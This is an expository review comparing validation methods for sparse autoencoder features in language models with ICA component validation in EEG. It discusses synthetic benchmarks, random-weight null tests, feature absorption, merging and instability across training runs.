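Synthetic data are the counterpart of a phantom head in EEG validation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them with random strengths. They gave four types of autoencoder the ideal settings of 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. They counted a generated direction as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

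When all 3,200 directions were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered almost none of them. BatchTopK, for example, found 3. These autoencoders still explained about 67% of the variance in the data, which many researchers would accept as a reasonable reconstruction. The fourth type, TopK, which allows exactly 20 active features on every input, recovered 99.9% of the directions. In a second version, some directions were thousands of times as common as others, as in real networks. TopK then recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, and the directions they found were almost all the most common ones. Similarly, ICA recovered the large sources well in the San Diego group's simulation, but that result was little evidence of how well it recovered the small ones.

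The threshold is lenient by EEG standards. A cosine of 0.8 leaves 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the direction's squared length unexplained, more than twice the 15% residual variance that many laboratories allow for a dipole fit. It still rules out chance, because the best of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions would typically reach a cosine of only about 0.35. The test compares only directions, the counterparts of scalp maps, and doesn't check whether each feature is active at the right times.

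Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) check both in *SynthSAEBench*. Their data contain 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated, and many form hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. They match each learned feature to the closest planted one and calculate precision and recall. They also report uniqueness, the number of different planted features matched divided by the number of learned features, which falls when several learned features match the same planted one.

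None of the autoencoder types tested was perfect. Matryoshka autoencoders, which also have to rebuild the data from smaller subsets of their features, matched the planted features best even though they reconstructed the data poorly. Matching Pursuit autoencoders pick features one at a time to reduce the remaining error. They improved the reconstruction by using accidental overlaps between planted directions, without learning those directions. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned the correct features.

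### Networks that have learned nothing

Snyder and colleagues recorded EEG through a cap that blocked all brain signals and still found components that looked like brain sources. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the equivalent test on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced all of a model's weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance as the originals, then trained autoencoders on its activations. In other versions, they kept the trained word vectors or used the weights from before training.

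For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge which marked words had activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for random and trained weights overlapped. A control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector scored near chance, so the scoring method can detect a lack of structure.

The likely reason is that a random network passes on structure from its input. If each word has a fixed vector, a feature can respond to the word *river* even in an untrained network. "Fires on the word *river*" is then a correct description, but the pattern it describes comes from the text, not from anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues used toy models to show that this is plausible, and that random networks may even add sparse structure of their own, but they did not determine which mechanism was responsible.

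A different measure did separate the networks. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activation is spread over different words:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of its total activation that falls on word i. A feature that responds to one word has an H of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an H of 3. In trained networks, H rose in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. In random networks, it stayed lower. But H was also high in the control with random word vectors, so a high value is evidence of abstraction only if the feature also has a good description.

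The results of the null test vary between networks. The chess and Othello measures easily distinguished trained from random networks, and Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues in which description scores also distinguished them in one-layer transformers. In Heap and colleagues' own results, the gap was clearer in the small Pythia models than in the large ones. They suggest that useful concepts in language tend to be rare, so a method that looks for rare patterns finds meaningful ones even in an untrained network, but useful concepts in board games can be common.

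Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network, the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma-2-2B, and randomised the autoencoder. They trained autoencoders with fixed random directions ("frozen decoder"), fixed random activation patterns ("frozen encoder"), or directions that could move only slightly ("soft-frozen"). Like the sphering control for dipole fits, this tests whether a method that has not found the sources can still score well.

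The soft-frozen version almost matched ordinary training, with a description score of 0.88 compared with 0.90, and 79% of the variance explained compared with 85%. But this baseline is only partly random. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can gain a component of up to 0.6 along a new direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so up to 36% of its squared length can be learned. The encoder is also trained without this constraint.

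The fully frozen versions are better null tests, and their results depended on the measure. They explained only 58 to 60% of the variance, so reconstruction quality distinguished them from ordinary autoencoders. A probing test finds the single feature that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it. On this test, the version with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as an ordinary autoencoder, and the version with a frozen encoder scored 0.65. An autoencoder with 73,728 features will have some that correlate with almost any concept, so high scores on this test are poor evidence that it has learned the network's own variables.

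### Switching features off and on

Switching off a feature subtracts its contribution from the network's activations x:

x′ = x − z d,

where z is the feature's activation and d its direction. Deleting an ICA component is the same operation, with the same side effect. If the network stores another variable along the direction f, the subtraction changes the reading of that variable by z(d · f). In the data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, each planted direction has a cosine of about 0.15 on average with its closest neighbour. Switching off a feature with an activation of 10 would change the neighbour's reading by 1.5. Researchers can then let the network continue from x′ and see what it does, which nobody can do with a brain after deleting a component from its EEG.

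RAVEL, a test that Korznikov and colleagues applied to their baselines, checks whether editing features can change one fact without changing others. It replaces some values of the features active on "Paris" with those from "Tokyo", then has the language model complete sentences. After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same. Ordinary autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74 with 160 or more active features. The version with a frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62, the one with a frozen encoder 0.63, and the soft-frozen one up to 0.78.

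Trained features did better than fully random directions, but the random directions achieved most of the same performance. One reason is that RAVEL selects which features to swap by optimizing for a successful edit. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, this can produce a working edit from directions that are individually meaningless. The MEG phantom test that kept the best of 40 dipoles had the same weakness. RAVEL shows that some set of features can control a fact, but it doesn't test whether a named feature has the effect its name predicts. To test that, researchers would have to record the feature's name and the expected change before the intervention, then compare the result with changes of the same size along random directions.

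Two other widely used scores also involve switching features off. For Spurious Correlation Removal, researchers train a classifier on deliberately biased examples, such as texts in which every doctor is male, then switch off the features most closely linked to gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. For Targeted Probe Perturbation, they switch off the features that matter most for recognising one profession, for example, and check whether other professions can still be recognised. In both, the researchers choose how many features to switch off.

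In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) advises against using either Targeted Probe Perturbation or Spurious Correlation Removal. Five runs of Targeted Probe Perturbation on one autoencoder, with 50 features switched off, averaged 0.094. Two single runs would have to differ by 0.083, almost as much as the score itself, for the difference to be reliable. With 500 features switched off, both scores fell as the autoencoder trained longer, as if training made it worse. On synthetic data with planted features, Spurious Correlation Removal with many features switched off gave higher scores to autoencoders that matched the planted features less well.

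RAVEL's combined score was much more repeatable, with a standard deviation of 0.001 around 0.706. But Chanin could not check it against planted features, because computing it requires editing a real language model. Repeatability doesn't show that the score measures the right thing, just as it didn't show that the false brain components recurring in both halves of the walking recordings were real.

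### Automatic descriptions as a plausibility score

The description score is the counterpart of the dipole fit. Researchers give a language model the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, ask it for a short description, and test how well another model can predict the feature's activity from that description. A high score means that a simple account fits the feature, just as a low residual variance means that one dipole fits a scalp map, but neither result shows that the simple account is correct.

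The score overstates how well a description would pick out sequences that activate the feature in ordinary text, because Korznikov and colleagues tested on 50 sequences that activate the feature and 50 that don't. Suppose a description classifies 90% of each kind correctly, for a score of 0.90, and the feature is active in one sequence out of 1,000. Among 100,000 ordinary sequences, 100 activate the feature, and the description fits 90 of them. It also fits 10% of the other 99,900, or 9,990 sequences, so fewer than 1% of the sequences it fits would activate the feature. The ADJUST program had the same problem when it selected blink components.

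Description scores are also too imprecise for close comparisons. In Chanin's repeated runs, two scores had to differ by at least 0.016 to be reliably different. The gap of 0.02 between the ordinary and soft-frozen autoencoders is only slightly larger, and it comes from a single run on a different autoencoder.

### Does a feature fire whenever its description fits?

Descriptions of a feature are usually based on examples that activate it, so they can't show which similar inputs the feature misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such misses. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts that activated it, asked a language model to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. They left the feature's written description out of the prompt because a vague one would produce texts that the feature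 should ignore.

They applied this to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Of 10,000 features sampled, 2,061 were common enough and still responded to shortened versions of their own examples. Of these, 1,347 had a description score of at least 0.9. Among those 1,347, 82 (about 6%) fired on at most five of the ten new texts, including 23 that fired on at most two.

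With ten texts per feature, chance explains some of the 82 cases. A feature that responds to 70% of similar texts would score 0.5 or lower about 15% of the time, but 0.2 or lower less than 0.2% of the time, so the 23 worst cases are convincing examples of features that are easy to describe but far from complete.

To check whether the generated texts were poor imitations, the team had people compare them with the originals without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. The failures were therefore mostly due to the features rather than to poor imitation.

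Sensitivity correlated only weakly with the description score (0.24), so a laboratory needs both measures. Average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders. Because of the filtering, the results apply to common features that don't need much context. The results matter most when researchers want a feature to catch every case of something, such as harmful requests, because a feature that looks right on its best examples may miss many others.

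### How many features match by chance?

When researchers compare thousands of features with one label, some will match by accident. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a statistical method called knockoffs to limit this. For each feature, the program generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection to the label. A classifier then tries to predict the label from the real features and the copies together. The statistic for each feature is

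W = |β| − |β̃|,

where β is the classifier's weight on the real feature and β̃ its weight on the copy. If a feature carries no information about the label beyond what the other features provide, it and its copy are interchangeable, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones arose by chance. The method accepts all features with W ≥ τ, choosing the smallest τ for which

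(1 + number of features with W ≤ −τ) / (number of features with W ≥ τ) ≤ 0.1.

This aims to keep false discoveries to 10% on average. The surrogate test with shuffled heartbeats is similar because it compares a real effect with effects from data that have the same structure but no true link.

Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labeled positive or negative, and the 512 most active of the 32,768 features in an autoencoder for the smallest Pythia model. With τ = 0.158, 129 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower, since 12 would have put the ratio above 0.1.

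Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry real signal and the rest are noise or spurious correlations. But the test measures only whether a feature helps to predict sentiment, so a real feature that detects French words would fail it. A feature that duplicates information in another can also fail, because the classifier may need only one of them. Enkhbayar interprets features with strongly negative values as misleading, but some negative values would occur by chance alone. The 10% limit assumes that the copies reproduce the distribution of the real features, but Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution, and sparse features are zero most of the time. The result comes from one small model and one random seed. The method is useful for limiting chance matches with a label, but it can't show that a feature exists in the network.

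### Why validation may be harder than in EEG

Physiologists could study the eye's electrical signal in experiments that didn't depend on ICA, then use the results to judge components. Nobody has a list of the variables inside a language model. Researchers who test a feature for "sarcasm" choose the concept themselves, so a poor match could mean that the feature is bad or that the network doesn't represent sarcasm as people define it.

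Knowing the full state of the board doesn't settle which variables the network uses to represent it. Karvonen and colleagues found that features typically follow "my piece" and "their piece" instead of white and black, so they analysed only positions before white's move. If they had tested for white pieces in every position, a perfect "my piece" feature would have been wrong whenever black was to move. Cao and colleagues also describe a study by Vafa and colleagues of an OthelloGPT trained on championship games. It accepted a next move after one sequence of moves but rejected the same move after another sequence that led to the same board. A network can therefore represent the board almost perfectly without consistently using that representation.

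EEG fields are also known to add linearly at the scalp, and if ICA's other assumptions hold, theory guarantees that the correct components can be found. The corresponding idea for neural networks, that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, is a hypothesis. Korznikov and colleagues point out that even if it is true, classical theory gives no general guarantee that dictionary learning finds the correct directions. Synthetic tests build the hypothesis into the data, so they cannot test it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat their benchmark as a minimum standard, since an autoencoder that fails when the hypothesis holds is unlikely to work on a real language model.

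### Why it may be easier

When a component is missing from an EEG analysis, the recording may simply have lacked the signal, whereas researchers can read every activation in a network without noise. In OthelloGPT, a linear probe's 99.4% accuracy shows that the activations contained the board state, so an autoencoder's failure to reconstruct it is due to the autoencoder.

Researchers can also repeat a test on a neural network with one thing changed, whereas in EEG they can't replay a volunteer's brain activity without a blink. Cao and colleagues took 3,923 games and made up to nine versions of each that were identical except for one move, which was legal in some versions and broke a particular rule in others. Any difference in the activations must come from that move. They used the distance the activations travelled from one move to the next to detect illegal moves, with an area under the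 curve of 0.68 for the raw activations and about 0.75 for the best autoencoder's features.

Null tests are also easy to run on neural networks. Snyder and colleagues needed special caps and ten volunteers, whereas Heap and colleagues could replace a model's weights with random numbers. Because there are no volunteers to tire, researchers can run the same intervention on thousands of inputs and as many random directions as they like.

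Being able to intervene on a network makes it easier to find out what a feature does than what it represents. Interventions can measure a feature's effects exactly, but researchers still need a candidate variable to judge its purity and completeness, and they have reliable ones mainly in games and synthetic data. Tests on game networks therefore have the same limits as tests on a phantom head. If an autoencoder splits one chess square among many features, there is good reason to distrust the features the same method finds in a language model, but success on chess doesn't show that it would find the right ones there.

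## Do neural network features split and merge in the same way?

Sparse autoencoders also spread one variable over several features and combine several variables in one feature, as happened with the state of a single square in the board games. Some of these failures have the same causes as in EEG, such as too few components or sources that act together. Others come from limiting how many features can be active at once, which has no counterpart in ICA. Researchers disagree about whether the failures mean that networks have no single set of true features, or only that the methods are immature.

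### Broad features break into narrower ones

As an autoencoder's dictionary grows, narrower features often replace a broad one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe an early example from Bricken and colleagues. A small autoencoder had one feature for text in base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits, while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded plain text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a similar split in the language model Gemma-2-2B, which had separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L".

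They don't consider this kind of splitting a problem in itself, because both features are easy to recognise and some analyses need the distinction. The left and right mu rhythms are similar in EEG. But when ICA splits a blink, the parts are active together and add up to the blink, so deleting the labeled component leaves part of every blink behind. Split features are mostly active on different inputs, so researchers have to find such a split by looking for inputs on which a feature is unexpectedly inactive.

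### A specific feature takes over from a general one

In feature absorption, a general feature remains but doesn't activate on some of the inputs it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found a feature in a Gemma-2-2B autoencoder that detects words starting with "s", with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't activate on "short", where a feature for that particular word activates instead. The "short" feature's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe, about a fifth of the main feature's cosine. But the "short" feature was about five times as active on "short" as the main feature usually is on the words it detects, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

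The team then had the model name the first letter of "short". Switching off the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for S far more than switching off any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction, switching the feature off had no significant effect. The "short" feature had therefore taken over the spelling information for that word.

The team reproduced this in toy data with four known features. Feature A was active on 25% of inputs and feature B on 5%. When the features were independent, an autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When B occurred only with A, the autoencoder learned one feature that was active when A occurred without B, and another that was active when B occurred and had the direction A + B.

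The sparsity penalty favors this solution. If the A feature activates whenever A is present, an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 of these two features are active per input. With absorption, the average falls to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, and the autoencoder reconstructs the data equally well. The A feature still has perfect precision, but its recall falls to 80%, and a researcher who looks only at inputs that activate it would not notice the drop.

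Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder the team tested and was more common in larger and sparser ones. Their measure counts only cases where one feature takes over completely, so it probably underestimates absorption. Absorption may explain Tian and colleagues' finding that features in larger autoencoders missed more of the inputs they should respond to.

ICA has no penalty on the number of active components, so there is no benefit to turning one off while another is active. When sources are correlated, as with the neck muscle and the patch of cortex, ICA can still produce a result similar to absorption because it forces its components to be uncorrelated. Making an autoencoder less sparse would therefore reduce absorption, but ICA has no equivalent remedy.

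### Correlated features merge

Autoencoders also merge features when the dictionary is too small. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, gave an autoencoder one feature to represent two variables with perpendicular directions, f1 and f2. When the variables were independent, the feature learned f1 alone. When f2 occurred only together with f1, it learned f1 plus about a quarter as much f2. When f2 was less likely if f1 was present, it learned f1 minus some f2.

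The mixture reduces the reconstruction error. Suppose f1 occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with f2 on another 10%, always with a strength of 1. A feature for f1 alone leaves an average squared error of 0.10, all from the missing f2. The direction f1 + 0.30 f2 reduces the error to 0.07, the lowest possible with one feature. PCA without mean subtraction would give the same direction. Reducing EEG data with PCA before ICA works in a similar way, because it also keeps the directions that preserve the most variance, whether or not each direction belongs to one source.

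A shortage of electrodes is a different problem. When there are more generators than electrodes, the extra generators contaminate the components even if they are independent of the others. The toy autoencoder had 50 dimensions available, so the missing variable caused a problem only when it was correlated with the variable the feature represented.

To measure merging in real language models, the team added 64 features to a trained autoencoder and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old features had contained parts of the new ones, they should lose those parts, so the team measured how far the old directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones. As a baseline, they subtracted the movement within the space spanned by 64 random directions. The result was much higher for small dictionaries but stayed above zero at every size from 128 to 65,536 features. Random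 directions may be too easy a baseline, because training probably moves features mostly along directions in which the activations vary a lot, and the new features also lie along those directions. The decrease with dictionary size is therefore better evidence than the result staying above zero.

A larger dictionary reduces merging but increases absorption. The small subsets of features in Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption, but they merge features as small dictionaries do.

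The number of features that may be active at once also matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated toy data with an average of 11 active features per input and trained autoencoders that used 5, 11 or 18 features per input. With 11, the autoencoder learned the true features exactly. With 5, it mixed correlated features, which affected every feature it learned. With 18, it also mixed features but still learned many correctly. ICA has no such setting. The nearest equivalent is the number of components to extract, which a laboratory can at least base on the number of electrodes. Nobody knows how many features are active in a language model.

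### Different starting points give different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on a small Pythia model, using the same text in the same order but different random starting weights. They paired the features one to one to maximize their overall similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both encoder and decoder directions. Only 42% of the features were shared. For two autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

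Features without a partner had lower description scores on average, but many were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a score of 0.87, although its cosine similarity with its assigned partner was only 0.10. The share of common features fell with larger dictionaries and when more features could be active, and rose with longer training.

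When Makeig and colleagues ran ICA twice on the same data in 1996, the results were much more repeatable, but that test involved only 14 components and compared their time courses instead of their directions.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared in the others. In their main setting, 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, while 10% of them reappeared in at most 5% of the runs. With far more training, this rarely reappearing group shrank to about 8%.

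The features that rarely reappeared mattered less to the network. They were active on 0.18% of words and word pieces, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. To allow for this, the team switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but the reconstruction still worsened much less and the text-prediction error rose less.

However, the unstable features together occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions differed. To show how this can happen, the team generated data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had their own directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared across runs only about a quarter of the time. Any sum of features in a plane is a point in that plane, and other directions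 can reconstruct that point as well as the original ones.

The two components of a travelling brain wave are ambiguous in the same way. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their toy data show that a shared plane can cause instability, but not that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

### Moving features between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of different sizes by moving features between them, which they call stitching. They used eight autoencoders on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two on Gemma-2-2B. They added one feature at a time from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. The error fell if the feature carried information that the smaller autoencoder lacked, and rose if it duplicated information already there, in which case they could swap it with its counterparts instead.

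Testing every combination would have taken too long, so as a shortcut the study counted a feature as new if its cosine with every feature in the smaller GPT-2 dictionary was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 autoencoder were new compared with the smallest. One responded to the phrase "make sure". The nearest features in the smaller autoencoder had a cosine of only about 0.3 with it, and that autoencoder did noticeably worse on text where it was active. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete.

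Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several in the smaller ones, which suggests that they were combinations. The team explains this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can represent these with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, so that only one is active. If colour and shape varied independently, ICA would tend to keep them apart, because it is designed to find independent components and the nine combinations are not independent, since only one can occur at a time.

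To break up these combinations, the team trained a second autoencoder, a meta-autoencoder, on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 autoencoder. It had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each direction. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size.

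The meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so the parts it found left out nearly half of a typical feature. The researchers also chose its dictionary size and sparsity setting, so its parts are no more certain to be basic units than the features it breaks up.

Small dictionaries are incomplete and large ones contain combinations of simpler units, so Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a unique and complete set of basic units. They recommend choosing the size that suits the task. They leave open the possibility that basic units exist, and note that they studied only two models and no very large autoencoders.

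### A theory in which true features exist

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that true features can exist even though autoencoders of different sizes disagree. Their theory assumes that a network represents an input x as

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M,

where the aᵢ are fixed directions, the zᵢ are strengths that can't be negative, and at most K of the M strengths are above zero for any input. The directions must also overlap little enough that the strengths can be recovered from f(x). Peng and colleagues call these features atomic.

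They prove that if every combination of K features occurs with freely varying strengths, this description is unique in the sense that no other dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer active features. Any smaller dictionary must then use at least twice as many for some inputs. The condition on strengths matters for the blue square because a single direction can replace blue and square only if their strengths always have the same ratio.

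Hierarchies break the condition. If "golden retriever" (g) occurs only with "dog" (d), then for any positive λ,

z_d a_d + z_g a_g = (z_d + λz_g) a_d + z_g (a_g − λa_d).

Both sides use two features that are active on the same inputs, but their "golden retriever" directions differ. So even if the theory is right, the data determine when these features are active but not their exact directions and strengths.

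The paper's second result concerns dictionaries that are too small. With the right sparsity, a dictionary of size m should contain every atomic feature whose frequency p satisfies

p ≥ C T(m),

where T(m) is the total frequency of all features rarer than the m most common and C is a constant. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones. The guarantee itself is weak. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i² and C is 1, a dictionary of 131,072 is certain to contain only about the 360 most common features. Simulations recovered a much larger share.

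Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the autoencoders with 4,096 features had a match in every larger one, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions, while the principal components of those collections shared a median of 1%. This is good evidence for a common core, but 70% of 4,096 features is only about 2% of the largest autoencoder. The test provides little evidence about the other 98%, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger autoencoders agreed less when trained from different starting points.

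The theory also predicts that a broad feature that splits should return once the dictionary is large enough. In one example, the team looked for a feature that detects words starting with "a". For each two-letter beginning, the table shows the share of words that the best feature detected.

| Features in the autoencoder | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
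| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of those words. The paper attributes this to a shortage of features. With one feature for a whole family, the autoencoder learns a mixture that covers every member. With a few more, it learns one mixture of parent and child for each child, and with enough it learns the parent and the children separately.

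But the number of active features also grew with the dictionary in these tests, from 32 to 128. When the team gave the smaller autoencoders 128 active features too, the dip disappeared. They acknowledge that the splitting may come mainly from too few active features, so the example is better evidence about sparsity than about dictionary size. This fits Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues' finding that absorption is more common in sparser autoencoders.

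However, when Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active features on GPT-2 from 32 to 80, the share of stable features fell from 62% to 50%. If the right sparsity is the one that recovers true features, the two tests seem to support changing sparsity in opposite directions, though they used different kinds of model.

### No true features, or immature methods?

The best evidence against a single set of true features is that two autoencoders trained on identical data can reach similar quality yet share fewer than half of their features, and many of the unshared ones have clear meanings. Training a network to predict text doesn't obviously require it to store a fixed list of separate variables. Some information may also have no natural axes. For example, Leask and colleagues cite work in which a group of GPT-2 features form a circle representing the days of the week. Describing a position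 on the circle takes two directions, and any two perpendicular directions in its plane will work.

Absorption, merging and instability may reflect immature methods, because all three occur in toy data that researchers built from true features. Existing autoencoders would therefore produce these failures even if a network had a perfect list of features. Several of the failures shrink when the method changes. In the GPT-2 comparison, autoencoders with a simple penalty on total activation had 81% stable features and 0.3% unstable ones, although they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the standard type at similar sparsity. The stable features also account for most of the reconstruction of GPT-2's activations, and they nearly vanished when Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights. Peng and colleagues add that correlated activity among ordinary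 features can produce curved shapes, and that small sets of their features reproduce such shapes for dates and colours.

In EEG, a method can fail to isolate sources that exist. Eyes and muscles certainly produce signals, yet ICA spread eye activity over several components per person, and in some of Hipp and Siegel's volunteers it found no component for the spike of the eye muscles. It would be wrong to conclude that these muscles have no signal of their own. For the same reason, splitting, merging and disagreement between runs can't show that a network has no true features.

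This doesn't make it more likely that language models have true features. We can attribute the failures with eye components to ICA because we have independent evidence that the eyes are a source, and nobody has such evidence for a language model's features. The toy data also show that a method can fail when true features exist, but they don't make true features in language models more likely either.

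EEG also gives a reason to doubt that better methods must eventually find clean units. Cortical activity can travel or involve both hemispheres, and even a perfect algorithm with unlimited data could not assign a travelling wave to one fixed patch. A single recording can contain signals from the eyes, which are clearly separate sources, and waves that have no single correct division. A network could be similar, with some variables that have their own directions and others that share a plane. The stable and unstable features of GPT-2 are consistent with this. But a repeatable feature isn't necessarily real, as the false brain components in the walking recordings showed.

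The evidence described here doesn't settle the matter for either side. The proofs and the synthetic data are both based on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. Nobody knows the true number of features or how many are active at once, so a defender can blame any failure on the wrong size or sparsity, and a sceptic can call any success a convenient description. The largest autoencoders on the two embedding models had about 11,000 features in common, or 8%, but this overlap could reflect units that both networks use or only patterns in the text that both were trained on.
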